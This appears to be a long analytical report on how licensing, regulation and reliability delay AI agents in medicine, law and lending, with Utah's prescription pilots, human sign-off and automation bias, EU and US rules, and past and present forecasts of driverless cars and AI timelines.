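EU countries are adopting the directive at different times, which may provide better evidence. If fear of liability delays deployment, companies should be slower to launch agents that could injure people, or should restrict them more, in countries that have adopted the new rules than in those that are late. The first three countries to adopt them are small markets, and software companies often launch across the whole EU at once, so researchers may not see a difference until Germany adopts the rules.

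## AI agents in medicine, law and other high-stakes work

Regulators have let AI systems make decisions without a professional only in narrow tasks, such as screening eye photographs for one disease. Most other work that AI agents do needs no permission. Where the law requires a licence, a licensed person can often meet that requirement by signing off on the system's work.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

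Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can usually prevent the blindness if they find the damage early, but many people with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination. The program IDx-DR, from the company now called Digital Diagnostics, examines retinal photographs taken by staff at an ordinary clinic. It recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in a year, without a doctor having to read the images. In April 2018 the FDA authorized it through the De Novo route, the first time the agency had let an AI system make a diagnostic decision by itself.

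Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues tested the program in 2017 on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye learned to do it in about four hours. For comparison, experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 patients with usable results, IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. That miss rate is tolerable in a yearly test for a disease that usually develops slowly.

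The FDA decided about three months after the formal application. Abràmoff had started the company in 2010 and spent years discussing with the agency how to test such a device, so the rules may have delayed him more before the application than after it.

The test was little used after approval. Clinics had no dedicated billing code for it until January 2021, almost three years after the FDA's decision. Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for tests of this kind by mid-2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. The database does not cover every patient, but the true number would have to be many times higher to cover a large share of people with diabetes.

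Money explains clinics' slow adoption of the AI eye test better than fear of lawsuits does. A clinic has to buy a camera and find staff time for a test that pays perhaps $45, and the maker had promised to reimburse clinics for the program's errors. The test does help patients who get it. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes in Baltimore, everyone offered the AI test at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred to a specialist.

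### Utah's prescription pilots

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions. The agency that enforces the rule has to agree. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI system renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

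A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. Doctronic's system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests, and then renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 online urgent-care visits, in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 percent of cases but its main diagnosis matched in only 81 percent.

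The agreement ran from October 2025, and the service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). The short gap suggests that the licensing rule had been holding Doctronic back. But the company was slow to use its new freedom. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the system prescribed with no doctor required, although a doctor had to authorise every renewal at the time. That was still true seven months into the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. An online clinic could probably have offered similar doctor-approved renewals without a waiver.

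Results from the first five months, which the state published in May 2026, are mildly encouraging. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. Either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97 percent. Reviewers thought the system had been too cautious in almost a third of the cases it declined to renew.

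These figures measure agreement rather than safety. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case using information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a question it had failed to ask. The state has since started an independent evaluation. An earlier update, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, and outside testers had found ways someone might manipulate the system.

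Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it was running. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board urged the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the programme. The state refused, but it set up a joint working group with the board and tightened the terms. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before it can move beyond full review. The state also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills that can be addictive. The programme was meant to exclude addictive drugs from the start, so the board's worry about thin medical oversight had some basis.

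### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Choosing a drug is harder than renewing one that a doctor has already chosen. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system examines photographs of the patient's face and their answers to questions, and can prescribe only from a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

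ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which a doctor approves every AI-issued prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review prescriptions daily, after patients have received them, until about the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that. According to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations.

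The state's description is stricter. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can move on only after at least 95 percent agreement over hundreds of cases, and only if every case the rules required to be handed over was handed over. After a severe reaction, doctors go back to approving every prescription. Under the two accounts, Nolla would operate unattended for quite different amounts of time before the pilot ends in October 2027.

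Federal law is a separate obstacle that Utah cannot remove. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic programme, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company that relies on this signal has no certificate to show if the agency changes its mind.

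### Utah's stages beside aviation and rail

Utah's approach resembles how BEA introduced automatic landing and how Rio Tinto removed its train drivers. In each case the operator started with close human supervision and relaxed it in steps.

| System | First stage | Later stages | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident automatic landing | Autopilot flares while the pilots can see the runway | Automatic throttles, then steering, then fog | Calculations showing at most one accident in ten million landings |
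| AutoHaul trains | One movement in a yard | Journeys in a controlled area, then the whole operation | The operator's competence and independent safety assessments |
| Doctronic renewals | Doctor approves each one | Doctors check 10 percent, then random samples | 250 prescriptions in each drug group, plus agreed benchmarks |
| Legion Health psychiatric renewals | Doctor approves the first 250 | Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples | Over 98 percent agreement, then over 99 percent |
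| Nolla acne prescriptions | Doctor approves each one | Reviews afterwards, then samples | At least 95 percent agreement |

Rio Tinto's trains covered more than three million kilometres with a driver aboard before the regulator let them run without one. Utah's pilot programmes move to the next stage on far less evidence, after a few hundred cases, which is too few to reveal rare errors. That may be enough for a skin cream, but it is harder to defend for Doctronic, whose list includes drugs that interact dangerously with others.

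Pilots and train drivers could also see a failure as it happened. A patient may react badly to a renewed drug weeks later and never connect the reaction to the drug, so Utah's doctors could miss such failures.

Agreement with doctors is also an awkward standard because doctors disagree with each other. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Legion's first stage allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. If reviewers disagreed with Legion as often as the first reviewers disagreed with Doctronic, there would be about 22. State slides report that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with one another. If that is typical, a good doctor would also fail Legion's test, unless the company counts only the disagreements that remain after a second opinion. A regulator could use harm to patients as the standard instead, but would need many more cases.

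Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group that opposes the pilots, objects that staged designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. The plan does do this, and the stages at Rio Tinto were also meant to remove the human once the machine had performed well enough. The disagreement is about whether a few hundred cases are enough to justify reducing review.

### An English law firm and an American lender

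In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A letter demanding payment costs about £2, far less than a solicitor would charge. Many creditors would otherwise write off debts of this size or handle the claim themselves, so it is often fairer to compare the service with an amateur than with a lawyer.

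The regulator attached conditions that address the technology's known weaknesses. The system cannot propose case law, because language models sometimes invent it, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. The regulator licensed the firm rather than the program. Named solicitors, who can lose their right to practise, remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document at first and later only a sample, much like Utah's doctors.

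Lending shows how far automation can go when the law does not require a professional's signature. The American company Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal loans made by banks. By 2025 it reported that more than nine in ten of its loans involved no human work from application to approval. American law requires lenders to avoid discrimination and to tell rejected applicants why, but does not require a person to make the decision.

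At Upstart's request, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices consumer lending, gave the company a letter in 2017 promising not to take action against its model under fair-lending law. In 2022 Upstart asked the bureau to end the arrangement so that it could change the model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. Upstart evidently valued speed more than legal protection, but it could make that choice only because the letter was optional, and makers of medical software have no such option.

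### Work that needs no permission

Nobody needs a licence to write most software, answer a customer's complaint or summarise a contract for a colleague. Like the first push-button lifts in private houses, AI agents doing this work needed no permission to start. Some things that software controls, such as aircraft, need certification, but writing software rarely does.

Users of coding agents decide for themselves how closely to supervise them. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. No regulator had to approve this shift toward unattended operation. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them were replacing step-by-step approval with watching for problems.

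Poor quality can limit deployment even where rules do not. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again.

Blycha and colleagues believe that in most organisations, some people use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They give no survey figures, but the claim is plausible because an employee needs only a login to use an agent.

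AI companies can also use agents for their own research largely without prior approval, although the stakes may be high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They do not have to wait for the state's response before using the models. The strong claim that rules determine the pace of deployment cannot apply to this work, because there is no approval rule to remove.

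### What a signature is worth

Licence rules usually require a qualified person to take responsibility for a decision but rarely specify how long that person must think about it. A company can therefore let a machine do nearly all the work and pay a professional to approve the result. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop in the first phase "but the AI is still doing all the work".

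In Utah, every prescription renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases when no doctor reviews most of them. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets aside several professional-conduct rules for a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. The office maintains in its published answers that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with that clause. Patients can still sue, so the doctor's signature still matters in court even if the doctor has not read the file.

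Evidence from other settings suggests that people often check machines poorly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by simple software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered only routine, inexpensive tests, but 1.2 seconds is too short to review any medical claim.

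Experiments show that people who are trying to do the job properly also miss AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Both experiments used simulated cases. Doctors might take more care with real patients, but they would also have less time.

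If a system makes a mistake in one case in 100 and the reviewer catches a fifth of the mistakes, one case in 125 still goes wrong. A reviewer who catches half would reduce that to one in 200. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of mistakes as systems improve, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct answers in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, identify approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, as the characteristic problems of designs that keep a human in the loop.

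Requiring a licensed lawyer to sign court filings has not kept out errors made by AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By late 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who collects such incidents, had listed several hundred, some of them in filings signed by lawyers.

If sign-off is quick and inexpensive, licensing delays deployment much less than it appears to. It still keeps some professionals employed and makes clear whom an injured client can sue. But deployment is then riskier than the rule was meant to allow, and statistics on "supervised" use may include a lot of work that nobody really supervised. A careful review costs more, and if it takes as long as doing the work, the professional has no reason to buy the AI agent.

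### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are classed this way because of their purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, deciding who gets public benefits or helping judges decide cases. The others are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for both kinds of system.

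| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Makers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical records, log what the system does and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. They will also have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the Act mentions automation bias in particular. Makers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed purposes, which makes the regime closer to American car safety than to aircraft certification.

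The postponement happened mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Companies would have had to meet requirements without knowing what evidence would be enough, and similar uncertainty lengthened approval for the first makers of new medical devices. Even with the delay, a prescribing agent sold in Europe would probably need approval under the existing medical device rules.

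The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision for a human, which gives companies another reason to keep a person at the end of the process. European data protection law, which restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone, is harder to satisfy. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces a credit score, this can itself count as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. By that reasoning, a person who merely signs off on a machine's output does not make it a human decision.

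### American federal and state rules

Congress has passed no general law on AI in high-stakes work, so each field's existing laws apply. In medicine, a 2016 act exempts some software from the FDA's device rules if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that replaces the professional does not qualify. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved it, but the bill has not become law.

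Some states are restricting AI, while others are loosening the rules. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists can still use them for administrative tasks. Since January 2025 California has required a licensed clinician, not software alone, to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Neither law would necessarily stop a clinician from agreeing with the software in a second or two. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect. Texas and Wyoming have programmes like Utah's for suspending rules, and Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

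In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Illinois's ban stands unless a court or Congress overrides it. A prescribing agent that works unattended in Utah would still need a separate waiver or a change in the law to do the same in most other states.

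## Forecasts of autonomous systems, past and present

Between 2012 and 2019, carmakers and technology companies repeatedly promised driverless cars within a few years. They missed those targets mainly because the cars could not yet drive well enough, and sometimes because the business was not profitable. Lack of permission was not the main cause in any of the best-known cases. Sceptics made mistakes too. One of the most careful expected a service like Waymo's no earlier than 2032, but San Francisco had one by 2024.

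Most current forecasts of AI agents predict ability and leave out the time that approval takes. This hardly matters for work that needs no licence, but for licensed work a plausible approval lag can delay the median date by about three years.

### Promises of driverless cars

| Made | Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides near Phoenix in October 2020 | Ability |
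| August 2013 | Nissan: several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None on sale | Ability |
| August 2016 | Ford: driverless cars without steering wheels in taxi service by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | Ability and cost |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Driverless cars gave 0.27 percent of all American ride-hailing trips in late 2024 | Ability and cost |
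| May 2017 | RethinkX, a think tank: shared driverless cars will cover 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030 | Still open, but out of reach | Ability and cost |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and lost its funding in 2024 | Ability |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a taxi service in 2025, with an employee in the front seat | Ability |

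Limits in the technology explain the missed dates better than regulation does, because Arizona and Texas both allowed driverless cars by March 2018. Ford, General Motors and Tesla could all legally have started in one of those states on the dates they had promised. General Motors postponed its own 2019 launch, saying that Cruise needed more testing. Musk said in 2019 that some regulators, though not all, would approve his robotaxis. He was right about that, but the cars were not ready by the date he had promised.

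Ford's failure was partly due to cost. When the company closed its self-driving venture, its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off.

RethinkX's ten-year forecast began at regulatory approval, as though everything else would follow from it. Arizona gave that approval in 2018, but almost nothing followed for two years. In February 2026, only 5 percent of American adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, according to a survey of 5,119 people by Pew Research Center (2026).

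Sifakis calls the predictions of fully autonomous cars by 2020 completely wrong and blames the difficulty of making AI reliable. His verdict is fair for cars that people could buy but a little harsh for taxis, because Waymo opened a driverless service in 2020.

Researchers who weren't selling self-driving cars made better forecasts than the companies that were. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would outperform human truck drivers by 2027 and surgeons by 2053. By 2025, Aurora's driverless trucks were already hauling freight in Texas, though only on chosen routes. The researchers were forecasting only ability, which is easier to predict than when trucking companies would use it.

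### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most events, he gave a year before which they would not happen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also reviewed twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by about 2017. The deadlines for eighteen had passed, and he judged that none of those had come true, even late.

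Brooks's own predictions held up well by his count. He wrote that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and there is still no such lane. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so this one counts as correct however long the lane takes. Scoring it alongside an executive's promise, which can fail only if the event comes late, favors Brooks. His predictions about things that have since happened are a better test.

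The most important of these is a driverless taxi service in a major American city that can pick people up and drop them off anywhere within its area. Brooks predicted that this would happen no earlier than 2032, but he concedes that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his date. General Motors had promised driverless taxis in big cities for 2019, about five years before Waymo's service reached this point.

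Brooks's defence is that Waymo's cars still need people. His mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), lists three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give the cars instructions, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars relied on the remote staff. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sometimes asked for confirmation first. The requests came faster than the staff could answer, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

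Brooks is right that companies had promised cars that needed no remote help, and that paying for this help reduces the savings from removing the driver. But the remote staff only give advice, so the service still counts as unattended. Brooks himself now counts services with remote help when judging another of his predictions, that fifty of the hundred biggest American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. That was generous, because it made the prediction easier to disprove. By the same standard, his 2032 date was wrong.

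Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis would not reach fifty cities before 2028 will almost certainly hold. Waymo was in about 15 cities in November 2026 and would need about 35 more by the end of 2027. Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not serve every street in New York's Greenwich Village before 2035. The obvious obstacle then was what the cars could do, but the date may now depend on New York's law.

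Some people declared the sceptics right too soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), a column about Brooks's predictions, described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. California had suspended Cruise's permits, but Waymo kept operating and later expanded. The column treated one company's loss of permission as a failure of the whole technology.

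### Driverless rides in 2027 and 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a panel of more than 330 AI experts, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024. The general public's median forecast was 12 percent.

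For 2027 the experts' median was 7.3 percent. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, put it at only 2.2 percent. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he said he probably gave more weight than the experts to physical limits and to dealing with regulation city by city. His figures come from assuming that the share doubles every year:

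0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027, and 2.2% × 2³ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

Waymo's growth supports Mayland's forecast so far. The company provided about 150,000 paid rides a week in autumn 2024 and more than 500,000 in November 2026. If the market has stayed the same size, Waymo's share is now about 0.9 percent, compared with 1.1 percent on Mayland's path. Reaching the experts' median for 2027 would require the share to grow eightfold in a year. Waymo's pace also depends on how many cars it can buy and how many cities it can prepare at once, so rules do not fully explain why Mayland's forecast has been accurate.

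Mayland's main worry was an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. One year without growth would halve his 2030 figure to about 8.6 percent.

Mayland also allowed for the time approval takes in mathematics. The panel had to forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. He gave a 2 percent chance by 2027, largely because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. The wait can be much longer, as it was for the Poincaré conjecture, another of these problems. The institute took seven years after the proof was published to announce that it met the conditions for the prize.

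### How forecasts of AI agents treat the lag

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers accepted a somewhat less likely scenario to make it more detailed. The dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

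The group has revised its dates several times since. It now tracks a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

- AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.
- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.
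- AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028.

In the latest update, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed (now 1) doubles every five months. He thinks Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so this simple calculation gives spring 2028. The date is sensitive to the starting point, and one study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although its researchers thought that figure was too low.

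These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group admits that it had not made this clear before, and that some of its forecasters had been making the assumption all along. The forecasts therefore include no approval delay, and the dates are not predictions of when AI doctors or lawyers will be deployed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If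 it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The definition includes price and availability but not legal permission, so a system could meet it while every state still barred it from practising medicine. The panel has also been cautious in forecasting ability. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported that a model had reached just over three hours.

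Economists do allow for delay, but usually as part of a general expectation that new technology spreads slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average they gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet they expected economic growth to stay close to its historical trend. Some cited the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, to which they gave a 14 percent chance, their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent otherwise.

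*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separates what AI can do from how much people use it. Its model, published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by a diffusion rate, the share of cases in which people use AI for those tasks. The last column below shows the product.

| | Tasks AI affects | Diffusion | Work done with AI |
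|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 2030, modest change | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 2030, substantial change | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 2030, extreme change | 50% | 60% | 30% |

If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but diffused only as far as in the modest one, it would do 10 percent of the work, a third of its share in the extreme scenario. Slow diffusion can therefore cancel most of the effect of fast technical progress. The model has a single diffusion rate for the whole economy, so it cannot represent an economy in which AI agents write nearly all advertising but no prescriptions. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

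Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest lag. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents a transformation over decades as the median outcome but gives no probabilities, so nobody can score it the way Brooks scores his own forecasts. They report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The Institute's expert panel expects that share to reach 18 percent by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger. That would be quick adoption for a general-purpose technology, though the figure would include a great deal of light, supervised use.

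### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

An AI agent needs no new hardware, so it can reach a million users in a day. Paris, by contrast, had to fit platform doors before it could remove its train drivers, and Waymo has to buy a car for every few passengers. Agents therefore avoid one of the largest delays in the history of train automation, though most of that delay was not approval lag. Faster distribution also makes regulators more nervous, because they can no longer watch a small deployment before a large one arrives.

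Developers can also gather evidence in parallel. A hospital could run an agent alongside its doctors for months and record what it would have done, without changing patients' care. If a hundred hospitals did this at once, collecting 30,000 cases might take weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor object that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, that privacy rules limit what it can share, and that an agent may have to learn each workplace separately. Their objection applies more to open-ended work than to a standard task such as renewing a prescription. Someone also has to judge the recorded answers, which costs more than running the agent.

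AI may help write the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It could search for failures, draft the documents and help the regulator check them. More reviewers made American drug approval faster, so help with reading applications could plausibly speed up approval too. But when nobody agrees what evidence is enough, a better-written application won't settle the question. If similar models built the agent, wrote its safety case and checked it, they might all miss the same fault.

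Competition between governments may loosen rules. Arizona drew self-driving tests away from California, and Utah is doing something similar with prescriptions. Developers can start in a permissive state, and its record can persuade other states. This works only if the system is ready, as Waymo's slow start near Phoenix shows. International rivalry may be weaker than some forecasters assumed. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese government consolidated the country's AI companies by mid-2026, but the group now thinks this has not happened.

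### Reasons to expect a longer lag

Bad legal advice is harder to count than crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a language model's high score on the bar exam shows little about whether it can practise law. They argue that the tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, are also the hardest to assess, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by approving narrow tasks with clear answers, as the English regulator did with small debt claims. Approval for the open-ended parts of a job would then come much later than for the routine parts.

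Regulators also lack an agreed test, and Europe has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI because technical standards were late. This delay should shrink over time, as approval times for new kinds of medical device did once the FDA published guidance. The first few AI agents in each profession may therefore wait much longer than later ones.

Copies of one agent can all fail on the same day, and a regulator who has approved it would share the blame. Developers reply that they can withdraw a bad version within hours, while a carmaker may need months to repair its cars. Fast withdrawal limits the damage when people notice the failure quickly, but it helps much less with a harmful prescription whose effects take weeks to appear.

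A serious accident could also turn the public against a whole technology. Washington's metro kept its automatic driving switched off for 15 years after a fatal crash, although that system had not caused it. But Uber's fatal accident in Arizona did not stop Waymo, which opened to the public there two and a half years later. The length of a backlash seems to depend on whether people blame one operator or the whole technology, which makes it very hard to predict.

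The lag may be shorter mainly because developers can collect evidence faster, especially for narrow, repetitive work, and longer mainly because of what the evidence has to prove. Together, these reasons suggest a wider range of lags, from months for many tasks to ten years or more for a few licensed roles.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster can combine a distribution for when an agent becomes reliable enough with one for the approval lag. The chance that regulators have permitted the agent by year *t* is

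P(permitted by *t*) = Σₖ P(lag = *k* years) × P(reliable by *t* − *k*)

This assumes that the lag does not depend on when the agent becomes reliable.

For reliability, the example uses a forecast by one member of the AI Futures Project, who gave Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. These figures are only a stand-in, because that milestone concerns coding. The chances for the years in between are invented, as are the lags, though the lags stay within the range of the historical cases.

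- **Unlicensed role**, such as answering customers' complaints: an 80 percent chance of no lag and a 20 percent chance of one year, while insurers or large customers make their own checks.
- **Licensed role**, such as prescribing without a doctor: a 50 percent chance of one year, a 30 percent chance of three years and a 20 percent chance of ten years.

| By the start of | Reliable enough | Permitted, unlicensed role | Permitted, licensed role |
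|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2028 | 25% | 22% | 5% |
| 2029 | 40% | 37% | 13% |
| 2030 | 60% | 56% | 23% |
| 2031 | 64% | 63% | 38% |
| 2032 | 68% | 67% | 44% |
| 2033 | 72% | 71% | 52% |
| 2035 | 80% | 79% | 58% |

For example, the licensed figure for 2031 is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 38 percent. The ten-year lag adds nothing yet, because the agent would have had to be reliable in 2021.

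The agent has an even chance of being reliable enough by about the middle of 2029. The median date of permission is about two months later for the unlicensed role and more than three years later, in autumn 2032, for the licensed one, even though the licensed role has a 50% chance of a lag of only one year. If the forecaster dropped the possibility of a ten-year wait and raised the other two chances in proportion, the licensed median would be in mid-2031, over a year earlier.

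The lag between capability and deployment matters less to forecasters who expect reliable agents much later. The Institute's experts put the middle half of their AGI dates between 2039 and 2065, and adding three years would barely change a forecast that already spans 26 years. The lag matters most to forecasters who expect capable agents soon, and they often leave it out.

The licensed column also covers only unattended work. A doctor who signs the agent's prescriptions could use it years before it is licensed to work alone, and the number of patients treated might be almost the same either way.

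### AI inside AI companies

The approval lag is weak evidence of how soon AI companies will automate their own research. A company that builds a coding agent can give it to its engineers the same day. Nobody needs a licence to write the code, ordinary mistakes mostly harm the company itself, and automatic tests catch many of them. The company mostly has to satisfy itself, whereas a robotaxi company has to satisfy strangers who never agreed to share the road with its cars.

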